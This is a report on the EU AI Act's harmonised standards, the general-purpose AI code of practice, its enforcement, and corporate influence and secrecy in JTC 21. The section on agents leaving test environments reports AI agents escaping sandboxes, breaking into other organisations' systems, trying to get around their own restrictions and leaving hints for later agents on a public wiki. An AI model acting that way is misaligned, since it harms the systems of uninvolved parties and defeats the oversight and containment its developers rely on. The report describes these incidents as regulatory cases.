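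The Commission knew about the problem. In April, Kroet's Euronews article *EU Commission ready to step in if AI standards delayed* had reported that the standards would be ready only in 2026 and quoted a Commission spokesperson on the delay. Officials probably chose the August date when they started drafting the request, and kept it through the consultations and the member states' vote.

The rest of the request was more useful. It finally asked for harmonised standards in support of an existing law. It also required CEN and CENELEC to report every three months instead of every six and to give the Commission access to an overall project plan. They could now base a standard on an ISO or IEC document only if that document was compatible with the Act's purpose and definitions.

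In its slides in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), the secretariat of JTC 21 gave national officials yet another date for the new deadline, August 2026, which was a year later than the deadline in the Commission's decision. The secretariat may have confused the deadline with the month in which the high-risk duties were due to apply.

### Why the standards were late

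The changing text of the Act explains part of the delay, mostly in the first year. CEN and CENELEC accepted the first request while the Act was still a proposal, and the final text entered into force only on 1 August 2024. If the original 23-month schedule had started on that day, the deadline would have fallen in early July 2026, and CEN and CENELEC would have been only days late when they adopted their first standard, on quality management, on 12 July 2026. But the experts had already been working for a year when the Act entered into force, and none of the other standards was ready in July 2026.

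The Commission and the JTC 21 secretariat both pointed to the subject matter, which they described as technically complex and new. The newsletter adamleonsmith says more bluntly that the regulator wants standards in areas with no existing state of the art. The order in which the drafts progressed supports this explanation. The quality management standard could build on ISO 9001, the general standard on quality management, and ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI. The version that went to public enquiry, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), has an annex for each of them that matches their clauses to its own. In December 2025, when that draft was already at enquiry, the groups writing about datasets and bias had not yet produced a working draft.

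At a JTC 21 meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, Commission representatives gave a different main reason, a shortage of technical expertise, as the December edition of ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports. About 200 participants from 22 European countries had registered for the meeting, but according to the secretariat's slides, many of the experts who had joined the committee were new to writing standards. The group on datasets was still appealing for contributions in December. Because the experts are volunteers, CEN and CENELEC can't simply move the best drafters to the most urgent text.

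A large committee also takes longer to agree. On risk management alone, the working group had to deal with more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of the text. The secretariat told the national officials that consensus was crucial for quality "but does take time". This is fair, but CEN and CENELEC knew their own rules when they accepted a 23-month deadline.

They were also slow to focus on what the Commission had requested. The Technical Boards waited until 30 September 2025 to stop JTC 21 from registering new projects with no direct link to the request. By then the committee had sent out a draft for public enquiry on the competence of professional AI ethicists, which is not among the ten requested areas. None of the requested drafts reached that stage until weeks later. Strict time limits for settling comments came only in November, with a new calendar.

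The Commission may also have delayed the experts. In the autumn of 2025, after finishing its discussions with the other groups, the cybersecurity group gave the Commission a preview of its draft. The Commission found that the text needed a series of improvements before it could become a harmonised standard, and the group had to redraft it comprehensively. Yet the secretariat had said in September that AI Office staff were assessing the drafts continuously. Either the staff had missed the problems or the group had not acted on their assessments. At the Copenhagen meeting the Commission promised to assess every requested standard formally before its public enquiry, which should reveal such problems earlier.

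EU product standards have been late before. According to the adamleonsmith newsletter, manufacturers of radio equipment had no harmonised standards for certain cybersecurity duties until 2025, so nearly all of them had to plan for expensive outside assessments. The revision of the European cement standard has taken more than a decade, and the newsletter suggests that AI may be a little harder to standardise.

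Given these precedents, the original schedule looks like the most important mistake. The Commission allowed 23 months for ten areas, some of which had no accepted practice for a standard to record, and CEN and CENELEC agreed to this. Better staffing and an earlier focus on the request would have helped, but they would hardly have made up a delay of a year and a half.

### The measures of October 2025

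The Technical Boards met from 14 to 16 October 2025 and adopted two measures to make the standards available by the fourth quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes the measures as exceptional and temporary.

The first was a small drafting group, made up of experts already active in JTC 21, that was to finish six of the most delayed drafts. Normally a working group writes its own standard and has to agree on the text. Here the working group would instead receive a finished draft "for information and final comments". The law firm CMS writes that the six drafts mainly concerned trustworthiness, datasets and bias. They include the texts that require the most difficult value judgements, such as which measure of equal treatment a recruitment tool should meet.

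Under the second measure, CEN and CENELEC would publish a standard without a formal vote if the public enquiry was positive. Their rules already allowed this when a committee made no technical changes after the enquiry. But public comments usually lead to changes, so the boards decided that JTC 21 would deal with the comments in the next version of the standard, which it would start preparing immediately after publication.

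Suppose a consumer group reads the draft on bias and notices that a recruitment tool could pass every test while ranking older women far below everyone else, because the tests cover age and sex separately. The group sends a comment to its national standards body, which agrees but considers the draft good enough overall and votes in favour. If most other countries do the same, CEN and CENELEC publish the text with the gap. If the Commission then cites the standard, companies can rely on it until a revised version replaces it. The consumer group could have prevented this only by persuading enough national bodies to vote against the whole standard.

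Experts in the working groups objected to the measures, according to the November 2025 ETUC newsletter. CMS reports that critics saw the smaller group of drafters and the shortened steps as weakening the "core principle of consensus", and that drafters within CEN-CENELEC expected serious harm to standardisation. The chair of JTC 21 responded with an implementation plan that took the experts' concerns into account.

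CEN-CENELEC replied that the working groups would still see every draft before the enquiry, and that the enquiry would remain open to all national members and stakeholders. The boards had also consulted the EU-funded associations that represent consumers, workers and small firms. The boards presented the measures as a balance between timely delivery and inclusiveness.

This reply is convincing on access, because everyone who could read and comment on a draft before still can. It is less convincing on influence, because an expert who helps write a text can argue for a different approach while the others are still undecided, but one who receives a finished text under time pressure can mostly ask for corrections. The Commission can still refuse to cite a bad standard, and companies may find a published standard with known gaps more useful than none. But the measures leave more of the responsibility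 for quality with the Commission, which had pressed for speed. CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* reports that at a meeting in late 2025 the Commission stressed the urgency of delivering the "long-overdue" standards.

The working group on quality management agreed unanimously on the text of the first standard on 14 October, the day the boards' meeting began, so the standard was not a result of the drafting group's work.

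### How the delay changed the law

In April 2025 the Commission's spokesperson said that the Commission might offer "temporary alternative solutions" if the standards were late. He also said that standards are voluntary and that companies could develop high-risk systems without them. This was legally correct, but each company would then have had to find and defend its own method of complying.

The Commission proposed to change the law rather than adopt common specifications, its own substitute for harmonised standards. The European Ombudsman, in an inquiry into how the AI standards are developed, asked whether the Commission would use common specifications to replace deficient standards. To write them, the Commission would have had to settle the same technical questions in less time, and the experts who understood the subject best were already busy in JTC 21.

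On 19 November 2025 the Commission presented the Digital Omnibus on AI as part of a larger package to simplify digital rules. It wanted the high-risk rules to apply once companies had the necessary support, including harmonised standards, but no later than 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Parliament and the Council dropped the link to standards and made the two deadlines fixed start dates.

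Under the Commission's version, the rules could have applied earlier if the standards had been ready sooner. But it would also have given JTC 21 some influence over when the law took effect. Companies subject to the law send experts to the committee, and any that preferred to wait would have had a reason to prolong the discussions. Fixed dates remove this incentive and make planning easier. Under both versions, the duties could apply before the standards are ready.

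Secondary accounts give different dates for the adoption of the Omnibus. Parliament's research service, for example, gives 29 May 2026. In the table, the dates of Parliament's position and the Council's decision come from the text of the act published by the Council of the EU (2026), the later dates from the Official Journal on EUR-Lex, and the date of the agreement in principle from the law firm Arthur Cox.

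| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission presents its proposal |
| 7 May 2026 | Agreement in principle on later deadlines |
| 16 June 2026 | Parliament adopts its position |
| 29 June 2026 | The Council adopts its decision |
| 8 July 2026 | Date of the regulation |
| 24 July 2026 | Publication in the Official Journal |
| 27 July 2026 | Entry into force |

The regulation entered into force six days before most of the high-risk duties would have applied. It postponed the duties for systems in the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices, it postponed them by a year, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

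Missing standards were one of several reasons for the postponement. In the preamble, the EU legislators also blame late guidance and common specifications, and member states that had not set up their supervisory authorities in time. Even with a full set of standards, some countries would have had nobody to enforce the rules in August 2026. However, the legislators mention the standards first when they explain why compliance had become more burdensome than expected.

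The delay will have effects after December 2027 because a high-risk system already on the market when the duties start to apply is largely exempt from them until its design changes significantly. According to the preamble, one lawfully sold unit exempts all later units of the same type and model. If a firm first sells a recruitment tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the unchanged tool to new customers without meeting the new requirements. The postponement gives companies another 16 months to bring such products to market.

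The legislators also removed machinery from the products to which the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply directly. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until that regulation has its own standards on AI, machinery manufacturers can use the ones JTC 21 writes for the AI Act.

### EN 18286, the first harmonised standard

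The working group agreed on its draft on quality management on 14 October 2025. The draft went to public enquiry that autumn, and the enquiry closed on 22 January 2026. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July, according to Digital Policy Alert, and published it in October as EN 18286:2026. It took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, after the Commission cited it in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

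The European Commission had earlier said that it would review the standards only after CEN and CENELEC had published them. But this standard was published and cited in the same month, so the Commission must have done most of its assessment before publication.

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* does not explain whether national members held a formal vote. The wording of the scope changed after the enquiry. The draft covered organisations that provide any kind of AI system, whereas the published text, as quoted in StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), is "primarily intended" for those that provide high-risk systems. The word "improvement" also disappeared from the list of what the standard specifies. JTC 21 evidently made some corrections before publication instead of leaving them all for the next version, though it may have treated these changes as editorial.

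CEN and CENELEC wrote EN 18286 to support Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. In the enquiry draft, the main clauses deal with:

- the company's strategy for complying with the law, and the responsibilities of its management,
- staff, skills and other resources,
- the design, testing and documentation of the AI system,
- suppliers, and later changes to the system,
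- monitoring after the sale, serious incidents and the correction of faults.

The draft defines quality as compliance with the law, while ISO 9001 also includes what customers expect. Employers may be satisfied with the recruitment tool even if it ranks older applicants too low, so a company that only listened to its customers might never notice the problem. The draft includes the people affected by a system among the interested parties. An annex describes how to consult these parties about fundamental rights, but it is informative, so companies do not have to follow it.

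A certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 is not enough, because the standard does not cover all of the Act's quality management requirements. A company that already has one can use the annex that compares the two documents to see what is missing. Smaller firms may not need all of EN 18286, because the Omnibus lets all small and medium-sized companies set up a simplified quality management system. The original Act limited this option to microenterprises.

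EN 18286 mostly sets requirements for the company, while the other standards cover the AI system itself. A provider can follow it to organise how staff collect, label and check training data, but this does not prove that the resulting dataset is suitable and sufficiently representative, as Article 10 requires. Nor does an orderly testing procedure establish what level of accuracy Article 15 demands. Separate standards are also still to come for risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, robustness, cybersecurity and conformity assessment. Technical documentation (Article 11) will not have a separate standard, but the draft of EN 18286 has a clause on it.

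It is also uncertain whether the citation of EN 18286 creates a presumption of conformity with Article 17. In its 2025 request, the Commission described the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15, which contain the requirements for AI systems. Article 17 is a duty of the provider and belongs to a different section of the Act. But the Commission still requested a standard for it, and the preamble to the Omnibus refers to standards that give a presumption for "requirements or obligations". The legislators evidently assumed that the presumption could extend to duties like this one. On a narrow reading, EN 18286 would be strong evidence of compliance but would not shift the burden of proof, and it would lose much of its legal value.

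### The other drafts at the end of 2026

The European Parliament gave the most recent official overview on 21 October 2026, stating that all the other standards were still in development. The table adds the latest reported stage of each. Many of the dates come from the calendar that JTC 21 presented in Copenhagen in November 2025, so they are planned dates that the committee may have changed.

| Draft | Article | Latest reported stage |
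|---|---|---|
| Risk management (prEN 18228) | 9 | Draft due in mid-December 2025, then public enquiry |
| Datasets (prEN 18284) | 10 | First working draft expected around the turn of 2025–26 |
| Bias (prEN 18283) | 10 | First working draft expected around the turn of 2025–26 |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight (prEN 18229-1) | 12 to 14 | Enquiry planned for 23 January 2026; divided into separate parts by September 2026 |
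| AI system logging (ISO/IEC 24970) | 12 | International enquiry due to close on 10 February 2026 |
| Accuracy and robustness (prEN 18229-2) | 15 | Enquiry planned for 11 February 2026 |
| Computer vision (prEN 18281) | 15 | Working draft open for comments until 17 December 2025 |
| Language processing (ISO/IEC 23282) | 15 | Committee draft open for comments until 12 December 2025 |
| Cybersecurity (prEN 18282) | 15 | Redrafted after the Commission's criticism; Slovenian edition dated 1 July 2026 |
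| Conformity assessment | 43 | Enquiry planned by February 2026 |

The cybersecurity draft is dated later than the others. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* (2026) reproduces the Slovenian edition of 1 July 2026. National bodies distribute drafts in this form for public enquiry, so the text had probably reached that stage by the summer.

According to ETUC, JTC 21 also planned an enquiry in early 2026 on its overview of how the standards fit together, which could help companies prepare while they wait. To finish the main standard sooner, the working group on risk management set aside its material for a catalogue of AI risks and intended to return to it in 2026. Companies will therefore probably get the procedure for managing risks before they have a common list of risks to check.

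Whether the remaining standards will be ready by 2 December 2027 depends on how quickly CEN, CENELEC and the Commission handle them after the enquiry. The citation of EN 18286 took effect 265 days after its enquiry closed. At that pace, another standard would be ready in time only if its twelve-week enquiry ballot opened by 18 December 2026 and closed by 12 March 2027. If the enquiry on the cybersecurity standard began on 1 July 2026, its citation would take effect in mid-June 2027, leaving companies less than six months to apply the standard. The Commission's early assessments might speed up later citations. However, EN 18286 had unanimous support in its working group and two established standards to build on, and most of the remaining standards have neither.

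The 2025 request also expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission will probably have to extend it or issue a third request for anything that CEN and CENELEC adopt later. Even the cybersecurity standard would miss that date by about two weeks if it progressed at the same pace as EN 18286.

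## The code in force: signatures, supervision and enforcement

Most of the large Western developers of general-purpose models have signed the code. By September 2026 the European Commission's list named 21 companies that had signed all three chapters, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The list also included smaller European developers such as Aleph Alpha, LINAGORA and Pleias. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the leading Chinese developers, were not on it.

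Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The second complaint has some basis, because the code normally requires outside evaluators and the Act does not expressly do so. But Meta has the same legal duties as the signatories, and it has to show that it meets them using methods that nobody has assessed in advance, so it probably faces more uncertainty than if it had signed.

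xAI, which develops the Grok models, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It said that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the code would harm innovation, and it called the copyright rules an overreach. It must therefore find another way to show that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright.

### What signing changes

If a company has signed the code, the Commission focuses on whether it complies. A company that has not signed must report its own measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act. The Commission suggests a gap analysis, which compares the company's measures with those in the code. For example, a developer that tests its models only with its own staff would have to list the lack of outside evaluators as a gap and show why its testing is adequate without them.

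Non-signatories may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models throughout each model's life because, the Commission says, it knows less about how these companies comply. Signatories can withdraw at any time, but they would then face the same closer scrutiny, so threatening to leave the code gives them little leverage.

The signatories have set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help companies apply the code consistently. It has its own rules of procedure and a published list of members. The taskforce is useful because the code relies on words such as "appropriate", which developers can interpret very differently. Agreements among its members do not change the text of the code, and a court could still read it another way.

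The AI Office has said it will review the code at least every two years, as the chairs recommended. If that period runs from publication, the first review is due by July 2027.

### A year without fines

For the first year after 2 August 2025, model providers had legal duties but the Commission could not fine them for breaches. The AI Office used that year to help companies prepare. It accepted that signatories might need time to put every measure in place, especially the cybersecurity measures, and promised to treat them as acting in good faith if they had not finished. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, describes supervision in that period as very cooperative. He is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, so he saw it from the companies' side.

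The Commission could still act under other laws. In January 2026 it opened a formal investigation into the social network X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, after manipulated sexual images appeared there. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the case concerns Grok. xAI had signed the safety chapter, but in January the Commission could not have fined it under the AI Act for a breach.

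### The powers since August 2026

The Commission has had its full powers over model providers since 2 August 2026. It can require documents and other information under Article 91 of the Act. If that information is insufficient, it can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can also demand corrective measures and restrict a model's access to the EU market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

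The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit therefore applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The higher limits of €35 million or 7% of turnover apply to banned uses of AI, although some news reports mention them when covering model providers.

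According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year. He bases this on how authorities began to enforce earlier EU laws on data protection and cybersecurity. He also thinks an order to stop using a system until its compliance is proven could hurt a company more than a single fine.

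The AI Office needs technical staff to use these powers well, because a company's engineers will know far more about its model than any official. Associated Press' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the office was adding 38 people and that the Commission can interview company staff during investigations. According to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*, a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office and national authorities. Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, is the Lead Scientific Adviser.

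The AI Office also depends on people to report problems. A developer's employees and contractors can report it anonymously through a secure inbox. Companies that build products on another developer's model can complain to the Commission if they suspect that developer has broken the rules. Members of the public have a complaint tool too, but it does not accept complaints about the duties of model providers. A user who learns that a developer skipped its safety tests therefore has no formal way to report it, unless they also work for the developer or build on the model.

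### The first information requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests within a month. Mätzler dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler's date is probably more reliable because his firm deals with the AI Office on behalf of providers.

Mondaq describes the requests to model providers as legally binding, although the documents had the title "Simple request for information". Their legal basis is Article 91 of the Act, and an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer can lead to a fine. The Act has a separate procedure for certain AI systems, under which companies need not answer but can be fined for a misleading reply.

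Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that about ten developers of the most advanced models received requests on safety and about 20 companies received requests on copyright and training data. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko* reports that she named OpenAI and Anthropic among the recipients and said that Chinese firms had also received requests. Mondaq reports that more than 30 companies received requests on copyright and training data alone, but a Commission spokesman used that figure for the requests as a whole, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026).

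The AI Office sent its questions on training data to companies that had not published the summary the Act requires and had not taken part in informal talks with it. These cases are fairly easy to prove, since anyone can check whether a summary exists. The safety questions are much harder to judge. The AI Office asked how companies protect their models, whether independent experts evaluate them and how the companies monitor their use after release. Its security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

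The AI Office sent guidance on outside evaluation along with the safety questions. Virkkunen said the models had become so advanced that evaluating them required great expertise and enough time. The guidance gives companies a first indication of what the AI Office will accept as good evaluation, which the code describes only in general terms. Any companies that received the questions without having signed the code also received the guidance.

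### Agents that left their test environments

The question about environments was topical. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had broken into real organisations during similar tests. A misconfiguration had left supposedly isolated test environments connected to the internet.

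Officials told reporters the next day that both companies had informed the Commission before the incidents became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. No public record was found of when the two notices arrived or whether they were formal incident reports, so outsiders cannot tell whether the companies met the deadline.

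In October the Commission was investigating both companies over these incidents, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing the Euronews report, adds that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests. It is not clear whether these requests were part of the August round or came later. Virkkunen did not name the companies when she spoke about the requests in Dublin on 14 October.

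A third case was less damaging but much larger. Between 11 May and 2 July, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German wiki for software developers, to store results, exchange links and answers, and leave hints for later agents. Some also tried to get around their own restrictions or exploit security flaws in the site. Four cybersecurity researchers counted 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents.

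OpenAI sent the Commission an incident report about the wiki. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, confirmed this on 7 September but did not say when the report had arrived. He said officials were examining it and that such reports had to be precise about the measures a company proposes.

OpenAI may not have had to file its serious incident report. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) finds it hard to fit an occupied wiki into any of the Act's categories of serious incident. In *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, Constantin (2026) notes that the code's reporting deadlines don't cover this kind of event. The attempts to exploit security flaws might bring the case closer to a cybersecurity breach, but only if they caused serious harm.

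A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had sent no formal report on another security incident, known as "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* presents this as a failure to follow the EU's rules, but also says that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. If the threshold is unclear, companies largely decide for themselves what to report, and the AI Office can correct them only if it learns of an incident some other way.

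The Hugging Face case is easier. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the incident but that similar ones in future might escape the duty. If an agent broke out of its test environment in the same way but was stopped before it harmed anyone, the safety failure would be almost the same, yet the company might not have to report it.

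Hennis points out that the code requires companies to consider such near misses when they identify risks, and that a near miss can oblige them to reassess their safety framework or update a model report. They do not have to report the near miss itself. The code also lists monitoring public forums among the methods a company may use after release. Such monitoring might have revealed the activity on the wiki earlier.

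GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends that reporting duties cover near misses as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases, which the EU rules do not require, and a duty to share the lessons with other developers. Wider reporting would produce many more reports, some trivial, and the AI Office would need staff to read them. But the public learned of the 2026 incidents mainly from independent researchers, the companies involved and government evaluators, so the present reporting threshold has not reliably revealed such cases.

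### Does the Act apply during testing?

The investigations also raise the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes during a test. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. According to Constantin's October article, lawyers argue that the AI Office therefore has no authority over the incidents. On their reading, the Commission could fine a developer for releasing a model without adequate tests, but not for letting an unreleased model break into another company's servers during a test.

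Article 55 suggests the opposite, because it requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale or use. If the exemption excluded everything before release, the word "development" would have little effect. The code follows the broader reading, since it requires companies to test models during development and to isolate them so that they cannot copy themselves to other computers. The exemption would also be a weaker defence if the model was already on sale when it escaped.

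However, the code cannot settle the matter, because the Commission can fine a company only for breaching the Act. A signatory could break its promise to isolate a model and still argue that the Act did not apply at the time. It would lose some of the Commission's trust, but perhaps nothing more. If the lawyers are right, the code's rules on development depend mostly on goodwill, even though the incidents of July 2026 happened during development.

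### Still no request for model standards

On 21 October 2026 the European Parliament's research service reported that the Commission had not yet requested harmonised standards for general-purpose models. The Commission presents the code as a practical compliance tool comparable to such standards. This is largely true in supervision, because signatories know which measures the AI Office will check, but not in a legal dispute, because only a harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity.

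This matters more for some commitments than others. If the code lists a specific security measure and a signatory carried it out, the Commission can hardly call that measure inadequate, because it has already assessed the code as adequate. Signatories can be less certain that their evaluations are "state of the art", because the AI Office can judge this by guidance it wrote after they signed.

Signatories may have to wait a long time for a presumption of conformity. If the Commission had requested model standards on the day of the research service's report, and the first standard had taken as long as EN 18286, it would have arrived in March 2030. By then the AI Office should have reviewed the code at least twice, and may have changed its guidance more often.

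## Who drafts the rules: company influence and secrecy in both processes

Many of the experts who write the AI standards work for companies that will have to follow them, and most of the drafting happens in private. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, so this was largely their own business for a long time. It became a public matter when the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled that harmonised standards are part of EU law.

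### Two rulings of the Court of Justice

In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court of Justice ruled that it could interpret a harmonised standard even though a private organisation had written it. A builder had sued its supplier of crushed stone, blaming the stone for cracks in a Dublin building, and the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice to interpret the European standard for such stone. The Court reasoned that the Commission starts and monitors the work on a harmonised standard, and that the standard has legal effects only once the Commission publishes its reference. It expected the Commission to subject the standards organisations to "detailed monitoring" and to check the final drafts.

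The judges also ruled that the presumption of conformity did not bind the Irish courts when they decided whether the stone was good enough under the contract. They did not say whether the public could read harmonised standards free of charge, or whether the people who draft them must work as openly as a public authority.

*Public.Resource.Org* (2024) concerned free access to standards. Two non-profit organisations had asked the Commission for copies of four standards, three of them from the EN 71 series on toys. The Commission refused, to protect the commercial interests of the standards organisations, whose members sell the documents. On 5 March 2024 the Court annulled the refusal, finding an overriding public interest in access to standards that, because of their legal effects, form part of EU law.

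The Court did not abolish copyright in standards or decide whether the public may see how experts arrive at them. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman pointed out that the judges took no position on agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

The Commission accepts that it must disclose standards that form part of EU law. Since October 2026 this should include EN 18286, the standard on quality management. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) describes it as giving a presumption of conformity with Article 17, which is the kind of legal effect covered by the Court's ruling. Anyone should therefore be able to get the text from the Commission on request. The ruling does not cover the drafts on risk, bias and the other subjects until the Commission cites them.

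### Counting the members of JTC 21

Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that investigates corporate lobbying, published a study of JTC 21's membership in January 2025. It classified 55% of 143 members as representing companies or consultancies. Academia had 23 members (16%) and civil society 13 (9%), according to *Big tech’s influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*, an article on the study. Bram Vranken, a researcher at the group, called the decision to delegate public policy on AI to a private body "deeply problematic".

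The count shows who took part, but it is a rough measure of influence. It puts large technology companies, small firms and consultants in the same category, although a small firm may want very different rules from Microsoft. Consultants are especially hard to classify because they need not disclose their clients, so one who advises a large AI company is counted the same way as one who advises a city council.

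Only national bodies vote on the standards, so neither companies nor the EU-funded associations have a vote. Companies can still gain influence through employees who write the draft or help form their national body's position. A company with staff in several countries can help form several national positions, which few charities can afford to do.

However, the European Commission told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts in JTC 21's working groups. It cited the results of a questionnaire that JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness sent out in March 2025.

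The two majorities can't both be right if the counts cover the same people and use the same categories. A self-employed consultant might be counted as a consultant in the first and an independent in the second. The questionnaire's results also depended on who answered it. Outsiders can't resolve the difference, because CEN-CENELEC keeps the results on an internal platform that requires a login, and the platform's list of members doesn't give their employers. The Commission says it holds no official statistics on the subject.

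Even a perfect count would not show whose arguments prevailed. Suppose a company sells a recruitment tool that shortlists the same proportion of men and women but makes more errors about women. An engineer it sends to the group on bias argues that equal proportions are the right test. She may be correct, and she probably knows the subject better than most of the group. But a reader of the finished standard can't tell that the test came from a company whose product already passed it.

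### The case that participation was broad

CEN and CENELEC reply that they have done more to inform and involve outsiders on AI than is customary for other standards. There is good evidence for this. All four of the EU-funded associations follow the work, and some have important positions:

- Small Business Standards leads the working group that is responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment.
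- ETUC, the trade union confederation, has chaired the task group on inclusiveness since JTC 21 created it in January 2023.
- ANEC, which represents consumers, has experts in every working group.

ECOS, the environmental association, mostly monitors the work. Other civil society groups take an active part, including 5Rights, which works on children's rights online, and Equinet, the network of European equality bodies. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the Commission said that civil society was unusually well represented on AI.

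The Commission also defends industry's role on the grounds that turning legal requirements into specifications takes detailed technical knowledge and that companies are the main users of the result. This is a good reason to have engineers from AI companies in the working groups, but it doesn't explain why their employers' names should be secret.

Limited funding restricts what the associations can do with their seats. The EU gives ANEC about €1.37 million a year, ECOS €833,000 and ETUC €366,000 in operating grants, and Small Business Standards €1.65 million for specific projects. The total of about €4.2 million has to cover every subject of European standardisation. The Commission acknowledges that the associations still struggle with the length and cost of the procedures and with the way standards bodies are governed. The small drafting group of October 2025 also left them less chance to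 shape the most delayed texts early.

### What the public cannot see

Under CEN and CENELEC's internal rules, working documents should not leave the organisations that take part in the work. The experts also follow a code of conduct under which they should not reveal who said something, or whom that person works for, unless the person agrees or the information is in the official minutes, which are not public.

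Outsiders can read the work programme, the internal rules, JTC 21's website and ETUC's newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers by early 2026. The newsletter is useful for following timetables and disputes, but ETUC reminds readers that all current projects are confidential and refers them to their national standards body for details. The public cannot comment on a full text until the enquiry.

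EU law adds little to this. The article on "Transparency of standards" in Regulation 1025/2012 mostly concerns what standards organisations and the Commission tell each other. In its yearly report on the regulation, CEN describes providing drafts to CENELEC and ETSI under this article, but journalists have no comparable right to a draft.

The standards bodies could disclose which organisations take part and still keep the advantages of confidentiality. An engineer can more easily admit that her company's tests are poor, or give up a position her employer took last year, if nobody will quote her. The standards bodies also get part of their income from selling their documents, and free drafts could reduce sales. A list of employers would not reveal what anybody said or serve as a substitute for the standard.

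### The complaint to the Ombudsman

Corporate Europe Observatory first asked the Commission, on 12 May 2025, for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and for the agendas and minutes of the working group that writes the risk management standard. The Commission answered on 28 August that its digital department did not receive agendas and minutes directly and held no documents showing the affiliations.

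By then the group had complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in the EU institutions. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* (2025) dates the complaint to 16 July and the opening of the inquiry, case 1974/2025/MIK, to 26 September. The group argued that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that their drafting must therefore follow the rule of law. It wanted the Commission to:

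- publish the experts' affiliations,
- make consultants declare their interests and name their clients,
- publish minutes and working documents,
- improve the balance between business and other interests.

Teresa Anjinho, the Ombudsman, put 13 questions to the Commission in her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. She noted that standards writers would have to make technical choices and also "broader discretionary choices" about safety and fundamental rights. In its January answer to Corporate Europe Observatory, the Commission had denied responsibility for what the standards organisations produce "or the way in which they produce it". She objected to this denial, which she found hard to reconcile with the case law after *James Elliott Construction*.

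The Commission replied on 12 February 2026 and largely withdrew from that position. It accepted responsibility for detailed monitoring and for assessing the final drafts, but insisted that the standards organisations are responsible for the technical content. It had supervised the work in practice, with seven officials registered as observers in JTC 21. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards against the checklist the Commission uses before citation, and found problems with the level of technical detail and with how the standards fitted together. The Commission also wrongly listed its 2015 handbook for officials among the improvements it had made since the 2016 ruling.

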